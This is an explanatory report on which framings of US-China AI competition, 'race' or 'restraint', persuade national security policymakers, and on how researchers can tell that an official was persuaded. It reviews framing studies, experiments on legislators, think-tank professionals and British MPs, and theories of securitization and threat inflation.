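# Which framings of AI competition persuade national security policymakers

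## What are the race and restraint framings, and how can we tell that an official was persuaded?

Governments treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security because they expect it to change weapons, espionage, cyber attack and economic strength. Officials in the United States and China, which lead in building AI, sometimes describe it as a contest their side must win and sometimes as a source of dangers that states ought to limit. The description influences whether a government regulates its AI companies, which computer chips it lets firms export, and whether it negotiates with its rival. Companies, think tanks, scientists and campaigners try to persuade officials to adopt their view, and there is a small research literature on which of their arguments work.

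The American policymakers considered here are members of Congress and their staff, the White House, the Pentagon, and the departments that handle diplomacy and trade. The Chinese policymakers are the top leaders of the Communist Party, the ministries and regulators that carry out their policy, and the People's Liberation Army, the Party's military. Chinese leaders deliberate mostly out of public view, so there is less evidence about what persuades them.

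### What counts as a frame

A frame is a way of describing an issue that selects some features, names a problem and suggests a remedy. This condenses an influential definition from communication research. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that frames define problems, diagnose causes, make moral judgements and suggest remedies, though a given text may do only some of these. During the Cold War, for example, American news reports presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, communist rebels as their cause, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

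Emphasis alone can change a choice. Entman's main illustration is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. Seventy-two percent chose the cautious programme when told that it would save 200 people, but only 22 percent chose it when told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome. Arguments about AI rarely differ only in emphasis. A report on Chinese progress and a report on AI escaping human control also give their readers different facts, so a reader who changes her mind may be responding to those facts.

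*A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) cites a complaint by Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar that such definitions of framing are "too loose to have practical value", and responds with four tests from Cappella and Jamieson. A frame must have identifiable conceptual and linguistic features, occur commonly in journalism, be easy to tell from other frames, and be recognisable to people other than the researcher. The race framing easily passes these tests, but the restraint framing fits them less neatly because it combines several worries that call for different remedies.

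### Versions of the race framing

The race framing describes AI as a contest between states in which falling behind is the main danger. People who use it disagree about what the contest is for.

The simplest race framing describes AI competition as an arms race. In a clip on the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), US interior secretary Doug Burgum says the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Someone can hold this view without any opinion on whether machines will ever match humans. Politicians often draw conclusions about domestic policy from it. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), wanted America to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

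A more ambitious version describes a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind it. Once AI systems take over AI research, progress would compound, so that even a small lead would widen until rivals could not close it. The leader would reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and use it to design new weapons and defeat existing ones, including nuclear deterrents. This would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could dominate all rivals lastingly. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple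 Risk of an AI Race*). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds the essence of the view in an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The same paper denies that a race to AGI had begun by 2025, despite the rhetoric.

Critics dispute several steps in this argument. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) observes that a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to undermine that power's ability to threaten retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, doubts that either country could keep such a lead. Chinese laboratories trail American ones by months, and the American nuclear monopoly that began in 1945 lasted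 four years.

Other analysts see the contest as one over diffusion, the spread of AI through an economy or of one country's AI products through the world. On the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman, a former Obama White House official, argued that power lies in diffusion. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled," meaning that they take the technology very seriously and intend to put it into factories, hospitals and schools. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technologist, described a Chinese plan to bring AI into 70 percent of industry within four or five years. Drexel adds a contest over values, in which exported systems carry the norms of the government that shaped them.

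A diffusion race gives officials different reasons to act than an AGI sprint does. The reasoning of *The Manhattan Trap* implies that if AI spreads gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could keep rough military parity by developing and adopting it themselves. An official who believes this has reason to build power lines and seek foreign customers, but much less reason to gamble on a crash programme.

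### Versions of the restraint framing

The restraint framing is the description of AI as a source of dangers that states should limit, alone or together, even while they compete.

One danger is loss of control. On this view, developers will build superintelligence before they know how to keep it under human command, and humanity will permanently lose its power or die out. Amadori and colleagues observe that believers in loss of control and believers in decisive strategic advantage largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether the winner could control what it had built. An official who already accepts the case for sprinting could therefore come to support the opposite policy by changing her mind on that single point.

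Misuse by terrorists or hackers is a more familiar worry. Analysts mainly fear that AI will help small groups make biological weapons or break into vital computer systems. A government can act against this danger without trusting its rival, and often without slowing its own companies much.

Rendall and colleagues describe several ways the rivalry itself could cause an accidental war. Military AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and a state that is losing ground may automate part of its nuclear launch procedure. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can misjudge the military balance and both expect to win. Fear of a disabling first strike could make leaders quick to attack, even if the fear were groundless.

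These arguments combine into the claim that no one can win the race. Rendall and colleagues reason that at most one country can come first, and it may not be the United States; that the attempt may start a war; and that the leading country may lose control of its own machines. They address people who care about national advantage, accepting that states compete but denying that speed helps them.

### Holding both at once

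Officials commonly hold a version of both the race and restraint framings. ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on 13 September 2026, a day after the head of the AI company Anthropic called for a slowdown, President Donald Trump said he worried about ceding America's edge over China and that winning would itself help to address the risks. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) quotes Trump as saying the same day, "We can put guardrails", and then "whoever wins with AI wins". Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports a change in the order of emphasis in November, when Trump told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" but did not want rules that left the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. That claim about China is open to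 challenge, since Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that China regulates AI more than Europe does and that its internet regulator has checked over 700 models before release. Joe Biden's farewell address in January 2025 had also asked for safeguards while insisting that America lead.

Some of these combinations are consistent. An official can believe in an arms race and also fear accidental war, or want safeguards against terrorists and also want to sell AI to the world. A sprint to AGI is much harder to reconcile with a fear of losing control, because the speed that is supposed to bring victory is also supposed to bring on the disaster. Since some of the views are compatible, an official who starts to talk about guardrails may not have given up any part of the race view.

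### An early map of the rhetoric

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to measure how common such descriptions were. For *Mainframes* (2020), they searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019, drawn from a news agency and two outlets for defence and foreign policy readers. Their "competition" frame included arms races, Sputnik moments, bids for regional supremacy, battles for talent and any other rivalry. They also recorded whether each use was meant to urge a change, explain the world or criticise the frame itself. Explanation was the most common purpose. The Americans who most often used the frame to urge action came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

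Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, extended the search to 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. They found the competition frame 1,702 times between 2012 and 2020, compared with 688 for "world without work" (machines replace human labour), 670 for "economic gold rush" (AI brings vast wealth) and 480 for "killer robots" (weapons that choose their own targets). Competition and killer robots appeared almost equally often in 2015, when a campaign against autonomous weapons was at its most active. By 2020, competition appeared about as often as the other three combined.

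The competition frame was rare in the press. Even in 2020 it appeared in only 1.3 percent of AI articles, and more than 95 percent of AI articles over the whole period used none of the four frames. Imbrie and colleagues searched for "AI" close to words such as "battle" or "rivalry", so they counted commercial contests along with geopolitical ones, and 380 of the 1,702 occurrences came from PR Newswire, a distributor of press releases. They had no separate category for loss of control and counted "existential risk" as a sign of the killer robots frame. They suggest that a hardening among foreign policy writers before 2015 may have spread to general readers, but they are guessing from the timing. Their counts stop in 2020, well before the current argument in Washington about superintelligence.

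### Four steps of influence

Counts of this kind cannot settle what any official thought. As Entman warned, the presence of a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced the audience. It helps to separate four steps:

1. **Attention.** The official notices the argument, for instance by taking a briefing or asking about it at a hearing.
2. **Public wording.** The official begins to use its language.
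3. **Private belief.** The official comes to think it true.
4. **Decision.** The official votes, signs or spends differently as a result.

Persuasion means a change in belief or decision that an argument caused, so paying attention to an argument or adopting its wording is not enough. Officials' actions also don't always match their beliefs. A civil servant under instruction may draft a rule she thinks is foolish, and a convinced senator may never get to vote on the issue.

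The biggest difficulty in telling whether an official was persuaded is that officials' words may not reflect their beliefs. Entman noted that once a term is widely accepted, speakers who use another risk losing credibility with their audience, so officials have a reason to talk of a race whatever they think of it. The researchers Cerny and Truex found that security professionals do adapt their wording. They use the term "discourse mirroring" for putting advice in the prevailing language of threat so that it will be heard. Edelman suspected that policy works in a related way, telling Brookings that in America the race is more "a rationalization of policy" than its motive. Wording can also change because the government adopts a new term. Since autumn 2026 the Trump administration has preferred "superintelligence" as a word for AI in general, so a rise in the word's use may reflect only the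 new label and not more interest in machines beyond human ability.

| Kind of evidence | Highest step it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text counts | Public wording | People use words they do not believe |
| Surveys | Private belief, as respondents report it | A single survey cannot identify what caused the belief |
| Interviews | Private belief, and the official's own account of a decision | Memory is selective and officials justify themselves |
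| Experiments | Private belief, where answers are anonymous | Choices are usually hypothetical and effects may fade |
| Case histories | Decision | Researchers must infer the cause |

A convincing account of persuasion usually needs both experiments and case histories. Experiments give the strongest evidence that an argument caused a change, because researchers assign the versions to readers at random. Case histories cover real decisions, but without random assignment it is harder to show that an argument caused the change.

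### A worked example

Suppose an official at the US Commerce Department reads a think-tank report in March arguing that advanced chips would enable China to reach AGI first. In June she backs new export controls like those Washington imposed on chips in October 2022, which require a licence to sell or supply listed goods abroad. The report may have persuaded her, but several other explanations fit the sequence equally well.

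She may have held the view already. A researcher could check her memos and speeches from before March, and if she had long favoured such controls, the report at most gave her a better way to argue for them. Or she may support the controls because they could enlarge her office's budget or please a senator whose support she needs. To test this, a researcher could look for readers of the report whose interests ran against the controls. If they came to support the controls too, her interests explain less of her support.

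New facts are harder to separate from the argument, because the report may contain them. Perhaps she learned in April that a Chinese military laboratory was buying the chips. Researchers could compare her with colleagues who saw that intelligence but never opened the report, or run an experiment that gives different officials the same facts under different framings. Officials may also change position because they were told to. If the White House ordered the policy in May, officials who had not read the report should have changed position in the same week, and some may change back under the next president.

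We also could not tell from her decision which framing had persuaded her. An official might support chip controls to slow China and outrun it, or because they fear loss of control and want to buy time or keep dangerous systems in fewer hands. A firm believer in the race might even oppose the controls. On the Brookings podcast, Chan said that they slow Chinese laboratories in the near term but push China to change course in the longer term; the programme's summary points to a fully self-reliant chip supply chain.

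The strongest evidence would be a draft from before March that leaves the chips unrestricted and one from after March that restricts them using a technical threshold found only in the report, with no order or new intelligence in between. Outsiders seldom see such drafts while the officials are still in office, so they have to rely on published rules, interviews and the recollections of people with reputations to protect.

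## What do experiments on lawmakers and security professionals show?

Experiments can test an argument's effect without access to officials' private drafts, but they are hard to run on people in power, who are few, busy and guarded. The experiments discussed here mostly involve state legislators, think-tank staff or members of foreign parliaments, and only one tested arguments about AI policy.

### Emails about AI to state legislators

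In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each email invited the recipient to a webinar for legislators that December. The researchers randomly assigned each office one of six versions, which combined three methods of influence with two frames. Some offices received a story, some received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only basic background about the think tank. The frame stressed either technological competition or ethical harm.

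The competition story described the growing rivalry between the United States and China. The ethical story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Schiff and Schiff then recorded which offices clicked on the story or fact sheet, registered for the webinar or attended it.

The journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) reports that stories increased engagement by 34 percent over the control email and expert information by 28 percent, and treats the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, about 134 would have engaged with a story and 128 with expert information. The choice of frame made no detectable difference in either party. The researchers had not expected this, because so much discussion of AI policy treats the technology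 as a tool of innovation.

Legislative offices engaged more with the emails in states whose legislatures had more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed any AI law. The higher engagement in states without an AI law suggests that the emails worked best where people had little information about AI, so the same emails might work less well now that AI is a familiar subject in state capitols.

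A click shows only that someone, possibly an assistant, paid attention, although Schiff and Schiff call the stories "just as persuasive" as expert information. A legislator who thinks the Chinese threat is overblown may open the story to see what the think tank is claiming, while a colleague who already believes in the threat deletes the email. If 130 offices clicked on the competition story and 130 on the ethical one, the two would look equally effective even if the first convinced 100 readers and the second only ten. To detect the difference, the researchers would have had to ask legislators afterwards what they believed or track how they voted.

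The emails also only loosely compared arguments for racing with arguments for restraint. The competition frame mixed economics with geopolitics, so a legislator could respond to it out of concern for local jobs. The ethical frame covered social harms such as wrongful arrest rather than loss of control or accidental war. And state legislators do not set export controls or negotiate with Beijing. Still, the experiment shows that a warning about China was not especially effective at getting American politicians to open an email about AI, even though one might expect it to work on them.

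Other research on emails to lawmakers suggests that the sender and the lawmaker's party can affect the response. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* reports that a sender who tells someone else's story may come across as inauthentic and lose engagement. A think tank told Williams's story, so a victim writing in his own name might have done better. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) reports that Democrats and Republicans responded differently to the same kinds of evidence in a trial of material about behavioural health, so equal interest across the parties is not a general rule.

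### From attention to a vote

The Purdue researchers followed up their emails with a survey, which gives some idea of state legislators' views at the time. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) analyses answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states. Legislators chose between the statement that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its social and ethical risks manageable, and the statement that those risks are a major concern. Seventy-three percent chose the second, including 70 percent of Republicans. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait.

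Only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted took part, and those who answered a survey on AI may worry about it more than their colleagues. The pair of statements also contrasted risk with innovation and did not mention China. A legislator who ranked ethical risk above innovation might have answered differently if the alternative had been losing to China.

The parties agreed on the problem but not on the remedy. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom wanted lighter oversight. Jacobson and colleagues found the same split in actual bills. In 2019, Illinois legislators of both parties agreed that employers should notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, a proposal to make some employers report the race of applicants and hires drew Republican opposition,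 even though the proposal included no means of enforcement.

Lawmakers in Idaho changed their framing of a 2019 bill during the debate over it. The bill concerned software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents replied that this problem was theoretical, while the existing bail system was unfair in ways they could already observe. The sponsor, a Republican, then emphasized transparency, arguing that the public should be able to see inside the "black box". The bill passed unanimously.

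The new frame may not explain the result, because the sponsor had also changed the bill. The original version required proof that the software was free of bias, and the final one required only public access to information about it. Some legislators may have found transparency a better argument, while others may have preferred a weaker law. An experiment could separate these explanations by describing the same bill both ways. The same doubt arises when advocates of AI safety win support by talking about security or transparency but have also reduced what they are asking for.

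### Briefings that changed positions

Political scientists have occasionally persuaded legislators to do something more demanding than click. In the podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (Grossmann 2022), the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes working as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators in an unnamed Southern state who were concerned with veterans' affairs. In 2015 he met about 75 legislators. He had prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each legislator. Each briefing consisted of about a page of research and a short conversation.

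Zelizer then checked which of their colleagues' bills the legislators cosponsored, or publicly added their names to. He estimated that talking to 20 legislators persuaded one of them to cosponsor a bill. The effect is small, but cosponsoring is a decision, not just a sign of interest. Prior sympathy for veterans could not explain the effect, because chance had determined which bills each legislator heard about.

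Zelizer returned in 2016 to test whether the effect of his briefings spread to other legislators. Legislators in this state shared offices in pairs, and the office mates of those he briefed became more likely to cosponsor the same bills. This effect was about 60 percent as large as that of a direct briefing. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) describes cues from colleagues as one of three common ways legislators learn about policy, along with staff briefings and group discussion.

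One of his bills would have helped students training to become military officers. They took extra classes for their training and so used up a state scholarship before they graduated. The bill would have excluded those classes from the scholarship's credit limit. It seemed hard to oppose, but it would have cost the state money, and it failed. A briefing can persuade an individual legislator without changing what the legislature passes, because that also depends on money and the leadership's priorities.

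Short briefings on what a bill would do swayed some legislators. But Zelizer was also working on behalf of their colleagues in the veterans' group, so a legislator may have taken the briefing as a sign that people she trusted supported the bill. Random assignment shows that the briefings had an effect, but not how much of it came from the facts and how much from the implied endorsement. The bills were also obscure and fairly uncontroversial, and Zelizer expects colleagues to have less influence on prominent, disputed questions, where legislators already know more. A fifteen-minute briefing is therefore less likely to sway a senator who has been giving speeches about the AI race for three years than a state legislator who has never heard of the scholarship rule being explained.

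Still, many decisions about AI resemble the scholarship rule more than the race itself. Few members of Congress arrive with a view on how to measure a chip's performance for an export rule. The political scientist Christian Fong, who appears on the same podcast, argues that most congressional votes concern such technical matters, and that members cope by following colleagues who know the subject. He studied members who joined a committee mid-session, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved. After the appointment, colleagues who had often cosponsored the new committee member's bills voted with that member about four more times per session.

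Fong did not assign the committee seats, so his evidence is weaker than Zelizer's. Four votes is also a small share of the hundreds that Congress takes, but these pairs of members already agreed on 73 percent of votes, which left limited room for them to agree more. If the pattern holds for AI, an advocate may do better to convince one respected member of the right committee than to send a good email to every congressional office.

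### Naming names in the foreign policy community

Think-tank experts write many of the reports that officials read, and a good number of them enter government. In *Under Pressure*, the political scientists Cerny and Truex (2024) tested whether these experts take a harder line on China when others can see who is speaking. They collected 7,841 email addresses from the websites of 102 American think tanks and similar organisations, and 495 people completed their survey between August and October 2023. About two-thirds worked for think tanks or other non-profits, and 43 percent had some government experience, though only 15 people were in government at the time.

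Half of the respondents read that their answers were anonymous. The other half had to type in their names, and read that researchers at Princeton University and the Carter Center, a non-profit organisation, could see their answers. Everyone then answered the same questions about China. If professionals hide moderate views to protect their careers, those who gave their names should give more hawkish answers.

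Cerny and Truex found little average difference between the named and anonymous groups on most questions. They had predicted that junior professionals would feel the most pressure to conform, but the experiment did not support this. Instead, senior professionals gave somewhat more hostile answers about China when they had to identify themselves.

The anonymous answers were less hawkish than talk of a Washington consensus suggests. After Cerny and Truex adjusted them to the party balance of the Washington area, about 86 percent of these professionals had an unfavourable opinion of China, but the group was divided on what to do about it. Only 34 percent agreed that the United States must act rapidly to contain China, while 43 percent disagreed. Just 3 percent wanted the president to declare a new Cold War, and 78 percent thought the two governments should cooperate on shared concerns.

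One group did appear to change its answers. At the end of the survey, Cerny and Truex asked whether respondents or their colleagues had ever felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy, and 108 people (21.8 percent of the sample) said yes. Within this group, those who had given their names were more likely to call China an enemy, to want rapid containment and to favour defending Taiwan. The differences were roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale, which is large for a survey of this kind.

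There are reasons to treat this shift as tentative. Cerny and Truex label it exploratory, and they looked at many subgroups, some of which will show a difference by chance. Respondents also reported pressure only after half of them had typed in their names, which may have affected who was willing to report it. If moderates in the named group kept quiet about pressure while moderates in the anonymous group admitted to it, those who reported pressure would be more hawkish in the named group than in the anonymous group, even if nobody had changed their answers about China.

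Some people, equal in number to about a tenth of the sample, also left the survey when it asked for their names. They tended to have warmer views of China, so their departure by itself could make the named group look more hawkish. But Cerny and Truex argue that it probably hid part of the true effect, presumably because the people who left were the most likely to alter their answers.

The average result comes from a survey that only 6.3 percent of the people contacted completed. Only 31 respondents called themselves Republicans, or 56 including those who leaned Republican. Asking for names also exposed respondents only mildly, since an analyst who worries about what a Senate office will think of her may not mind what a Princeton researcher thinks. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that most experts misstate their opinions whenever they are identifiable, but it doesn't show how the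 same people would speak at a public hearing.

The fullest account of the study is a draft from December 2024, and Truex was still presenting the work as a university talk in March 2026 (Truex 2026, *Under Pressure*). Washington has changed since the survey. The political scientist Daniel Drezner wrote in his newsletter in 2026 that President Trump had become noticeably reluctant to criticise China after going to war with Iran. If professionals adjust their tone to suit whoever holds power, some may now have reason to sound softer on China.

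### How discourse mirroring works

Cerny and Truex learned more about professional pressure from the 55 interviews they held between 2023 and 2024. They set out to find people who misrepresent their policy views, and found a few. Far more often, interviewees with moderate views kept their recommendations but changed how they introduced them, which Cerny and Truex call discourse mirroring.

One interviewee said they usually began with the problems China presents, all of which they considered real, to establish credentials. Another said that anyone who talks to the administration or Congress must first reassure them about protecting national security, because they will ignore an expert who dismisses their concerns. A third compared the method to settling a quarrel in a marriage by repeating the other person's complaint before making one's own point. Some organisations did the same, avoiding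 the word "engagement", which one interviewee called a "dirty word", and describing existing programmes as responses to the Chinese threat.

Only moderates spoke of borrowing the other side's language, while hawks seemed comfortable saying what they thought. One interviewee guessed that colleagues talking about China in general presented themselves as about two points more hawkish, on a ten-point scale, than they were. If that guess is right, it would help explain why so many interviewees believed in a consensus that did not appear in the survey results. Cerny told The Wire China, a news magazine, that when everyone speaks in more confrontational language, people may seem to hold more confrontational views than they do.

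A few experts had faced cruder pressure. One survey respondent said senior colleagues at a think tank had suggested changes to a paper that would have made China seem more threatening than the author believed it was. The author refused. Of the about 75 written examples respondents gave, 60 involved pressure to be more hawkish or critical. Some people had felt the opposite pressure, especially in international development, where they sensed an expectation to support cooperation with China on health and climate.

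Interviewees also said that the language of threat can turn into threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. One recalled a campaign to stop American cities from buying Chinese rail cars because they could be used for spying. The interviewee thought this unlikely but was at a disadvantage in the argument because they could not prove it impossible. Another believed that people exaggerated the likelihood of a near-term war over Taiwan because Congress would not otherwise pay for ships and weapons the country needed. Hawks in the sample disagreed and said the government still underestimated China.

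Cerny and Truex did not ask about AI, but the same incentives could easily apply to it. For example, an adviser whose main fear is loss of control may want stricter security at AI laboratories and open her memo with the danger that Chinese spies will steal American models. A researcher who counts phrases would record the memo as race framing, and an official who reads it may back tighter security without hearing about loss of control. The adviser would get the decision she wanted without changing the official's beliefs about AI, or might even strengthen the official's view that speed matters most.

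The interviewees believed that mirroring made their advice more persuasive, but they only saw what happened when they used it and could not know how officials would have responded to a blunter version. An experiment could test this by giving officials the same recommendation with and without an opening passage on the Chinese threat. Researchers have tried messages of this general kind on members of the public, but it is unclear how far those results apply to policymakers.

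### Do officials respond like everyone else?

Officials usually respond to experiments in much the same way as the public. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental effects, each made up of one result from the public and one from an elite sample. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), he found that the two groups' responses did not differ in direction in over 98 percent of the pairs, or in size in almost 90 percent. If news of a foreign threat makes voters more willing to spend money on defence, it will probably make officials more willing too.

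The comparison concerns how people respond to a change in information, so officials and voters can start from very different opinions and still fit the pattern. For example, a message might raise support for chip controls by 10 points in both groups, from 40 to 50 percent among voters and from 75 to 85 percent among officials. Experiments on elites usually have few participants, which makes differences in the size of the response harder to detect, so some of the pairs that appear to match may actually differ.

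Nuclear weapons are an exception. Schwartz and Horowitz cite several studies that found relatively large gaps between elites and the public on nuclear questions, including one that compared German citizens with members of the German parliament. One version of the restraint framing warns that automated systems could start a nuclear war by accident. If officials think about nuclear weapons differently from the public, this warning may frighten voters but not officials.

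Schwartz and Horowitz examined that possibility directly. They first ran experiments on two samples of the British public, about 800 people in 2023 and 1,060 in 2024, and then repeated the main questions with 117 members of the British Parliament in October 2024. The MPs imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, the warning was ambiguous. In another, Putin explicitly threatened to respond with nuclear weapons, a threat that humans would carry out. In a third, he made the same threat but announced that an AI system would launch the weapons automatically if it detected an attack. Every MP read all three versions, with the two explicit threats in random order.

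| MPs' average answer | Ambiguous warning | Explicit threat, human launch | Explicit threat, automated launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of a nuclear launch by mistake | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Explicit threats made the MPs somewhat more cautious, as they had made the public. Automation made the MPs a little more cautious still, and they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line when a machine controlled the launch than when people did. Automation did not make them think a nuclear strike was more likely, although it raised the first public sample's estimate of that chance by about 12 points.

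Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why MPs would give way to a threat they considered no more credible. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, and preferred not to risk being wrong with so much at stake. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to defend to voters if they could point to an unprecedented automated weapon. If the second explanation is right, the MPs changed their decision with little change in belief, because politicians consider how they will justify a choice as well as whether it is right.

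The answers about accidents are the most relevant to arguments for restraint. Members of the public in the first sample thought a mistaken launch was over 13 points more likely when AI was in control. For the MPs, the difference was under two points, too small to distinguish from chance. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that policymakers may have more faith in the testing a government would do before switching on such a system. If so, an advocate who warns legislators about accidental war may need to explain why testing would fail as well as describe the danger.

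Specialists may be more receptive. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a survey by Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt of 85 experts from around the world, a large majority of whom believed that emerging technologies such as AI raise the risk of unintended nuclear escalation. That survey was not an experiment, and it covered a broader set of technologies, so comparing its result with the MPs' answers would not measure how far specialists and legislators disagree.

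There are also good reasons to be cautious about the British result. With only 117 MPs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Each MP answered similar questions three times and may have tried to appear consistent, which would shrink the differences between versions. The experiment also varied what an enemy did, not how a policy was described, which is what an advocate can change. An MP who trusts Russia to test its launch system might still want her own government to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

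Experiments on the public also matter because politicians pay attention to voters. Schwartz and Horowitz describe research by Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo on members of the Israeli parliament, who were more willing to use military force when they learned that the public favoured it, because they feared that defying public opinion would hurt them politically. In the United States, Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, studied campaigns that got citizens in New Hampshire and Michigan to contact their legislators about major bills, and found that the messages could have a large effect on how legislators voted. A frame that does not persuade an official directly may therefore still influence her through her constituents. This is probably less true of civil servants and intelligence analysts, who do not face election.

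### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments gave federal officials or security professionals a choice between race and restraint messages about AI. Security professionals have taken part in experiments on related dangers, but these usually vary the situation participants face, not the argument they hear. In one set of war games, which Schwartz and Horowitz describe, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues presented military officers, officials and academics with a crisis between nuclear powers. Some groups could exploit a weakness in the computer systems that controlled the enemy's nuclear weapons, and many of them did. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. The games show how professionals may behave once they have a dangerous advantage, but not what would persuade them to forgo one.

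To test the framings directly, researchers could ask congressional staff and Pentagon officials to read one of three briefings on the same proposal, such as safety testing for advanced models. One briefing would present testing as a way to stay ahead of China, another would present it as protection against loss of control, and the third would only describe the proposal. All three would contain the same facts. Half of the participants could answer anonymously and half by name, as in Cerny and Truex's survey. Any question about professional pressure would come before the request for a name.

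The researchers would then need to track what the participants did. For staff, that might mean checking, as Zelizer did, whether their members cosponsored a related bill in the following months. The researchers should also ask about a second proposal the briefing had not mentioned, such as a joint agreement with China to limit dangerous systems. If the China briefing raised support for testing but lowered support for the agreement, an advocate of restraint who used it would advance one policy while setting back the other, and researchers who asked only about testing would count the briefing as a success.

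## Does stressing a foreign threat work?

Experts who open a memo with the dangers of China expect the threat to make officials more receptive to what follows. Two theories, securitization and threat inflation, explain why that might work. Most of the relevant experiments involve the public, and they offer less support than the tactic's popularity in Washington would suggest.

### How a threat claim gains acceptance

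Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. The Copenhagen School, a group of scholars, developed the theory in the 1990s. In their account, a speaker with some standing, such as a president or a general, declares that something the audience values may not survive. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can do things that ordinary politics would block, like spending in secret or overriding a regulator. For an export rule, the audience may be a few senior officials rather than the public.

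In this account, persuasion depends only modestly on proof. An audience accepts a claim more readily when the speaker has authority and the danger resembles one it already fears. This may be why people who want a crash programme for AI compare it to the race for the atomic bomb. The claim can also be true, as it would be if a government securitized an asteroid on course for Earth.

Threat inflation always involves exaggerating a danger, so anyone who alleges it needs an independent estimate of that danger. The people who inflate threats may be leaders who want a war, armed services that want money, or people who are sincerely frightened. They address Congress and the public, often through the press, and their evidence tends to be secret or about the future.

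Political rivals often lack the means to expose an exaggerated threat. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials told reporters that Iraq had sought aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Energy Department thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets, but much of their reasoning was classified, so few outsiders could weigh it against the White House's version. Rivals also have little incentive to try. A politician who plays down a real threat may lose her career, while one who exaggerates a threat can later say that the warning averted it. Experts face a milder form of the same problem. Many of the professionals whom Cerny and Truex studied perceived "hawkflation" or "groupthink" in discussions of China, and an expert who thinks everyone else has overstated the danger has little to gain from saying so first.

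Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because exaggerations sometimes persist even after one of the best-informed people in government corrects them. In 2015 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, twice told Congress that a "Cyber Armageddon" was not a realistic picture of the threat from hackers. That February, the head of the National Security Agency nevertheless called the hacking of Sony Pictures a "cyber Pearl Harbor". In August, Senator Susan Collins urged colleagues to pass a bill on sharing information about cyber attacks to make a "cyber 9/11" less likely. The bill passed, but it was fairly ordinary and might have passed without the comparison.

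Claims about Chinese AI are in some respects easier to check than claims about Iraqi tubes or the Soviet missiles of the late 1950s, because outsiders can test the models that Chinese companies release. But they cannot see what the Chinese military does with those models or what its leaders intend, so exaggerations about those subjects are the most likely to last.

### The arms race experiment of 2018

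The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then based at Oxford University, tested several messages about an AI arms race on 2,000 Americans in 2018 and published the results in 2019. The experiment predates ChatGPT and the 2022 chip controls, so it shows how people responded when few had thought much about AI.

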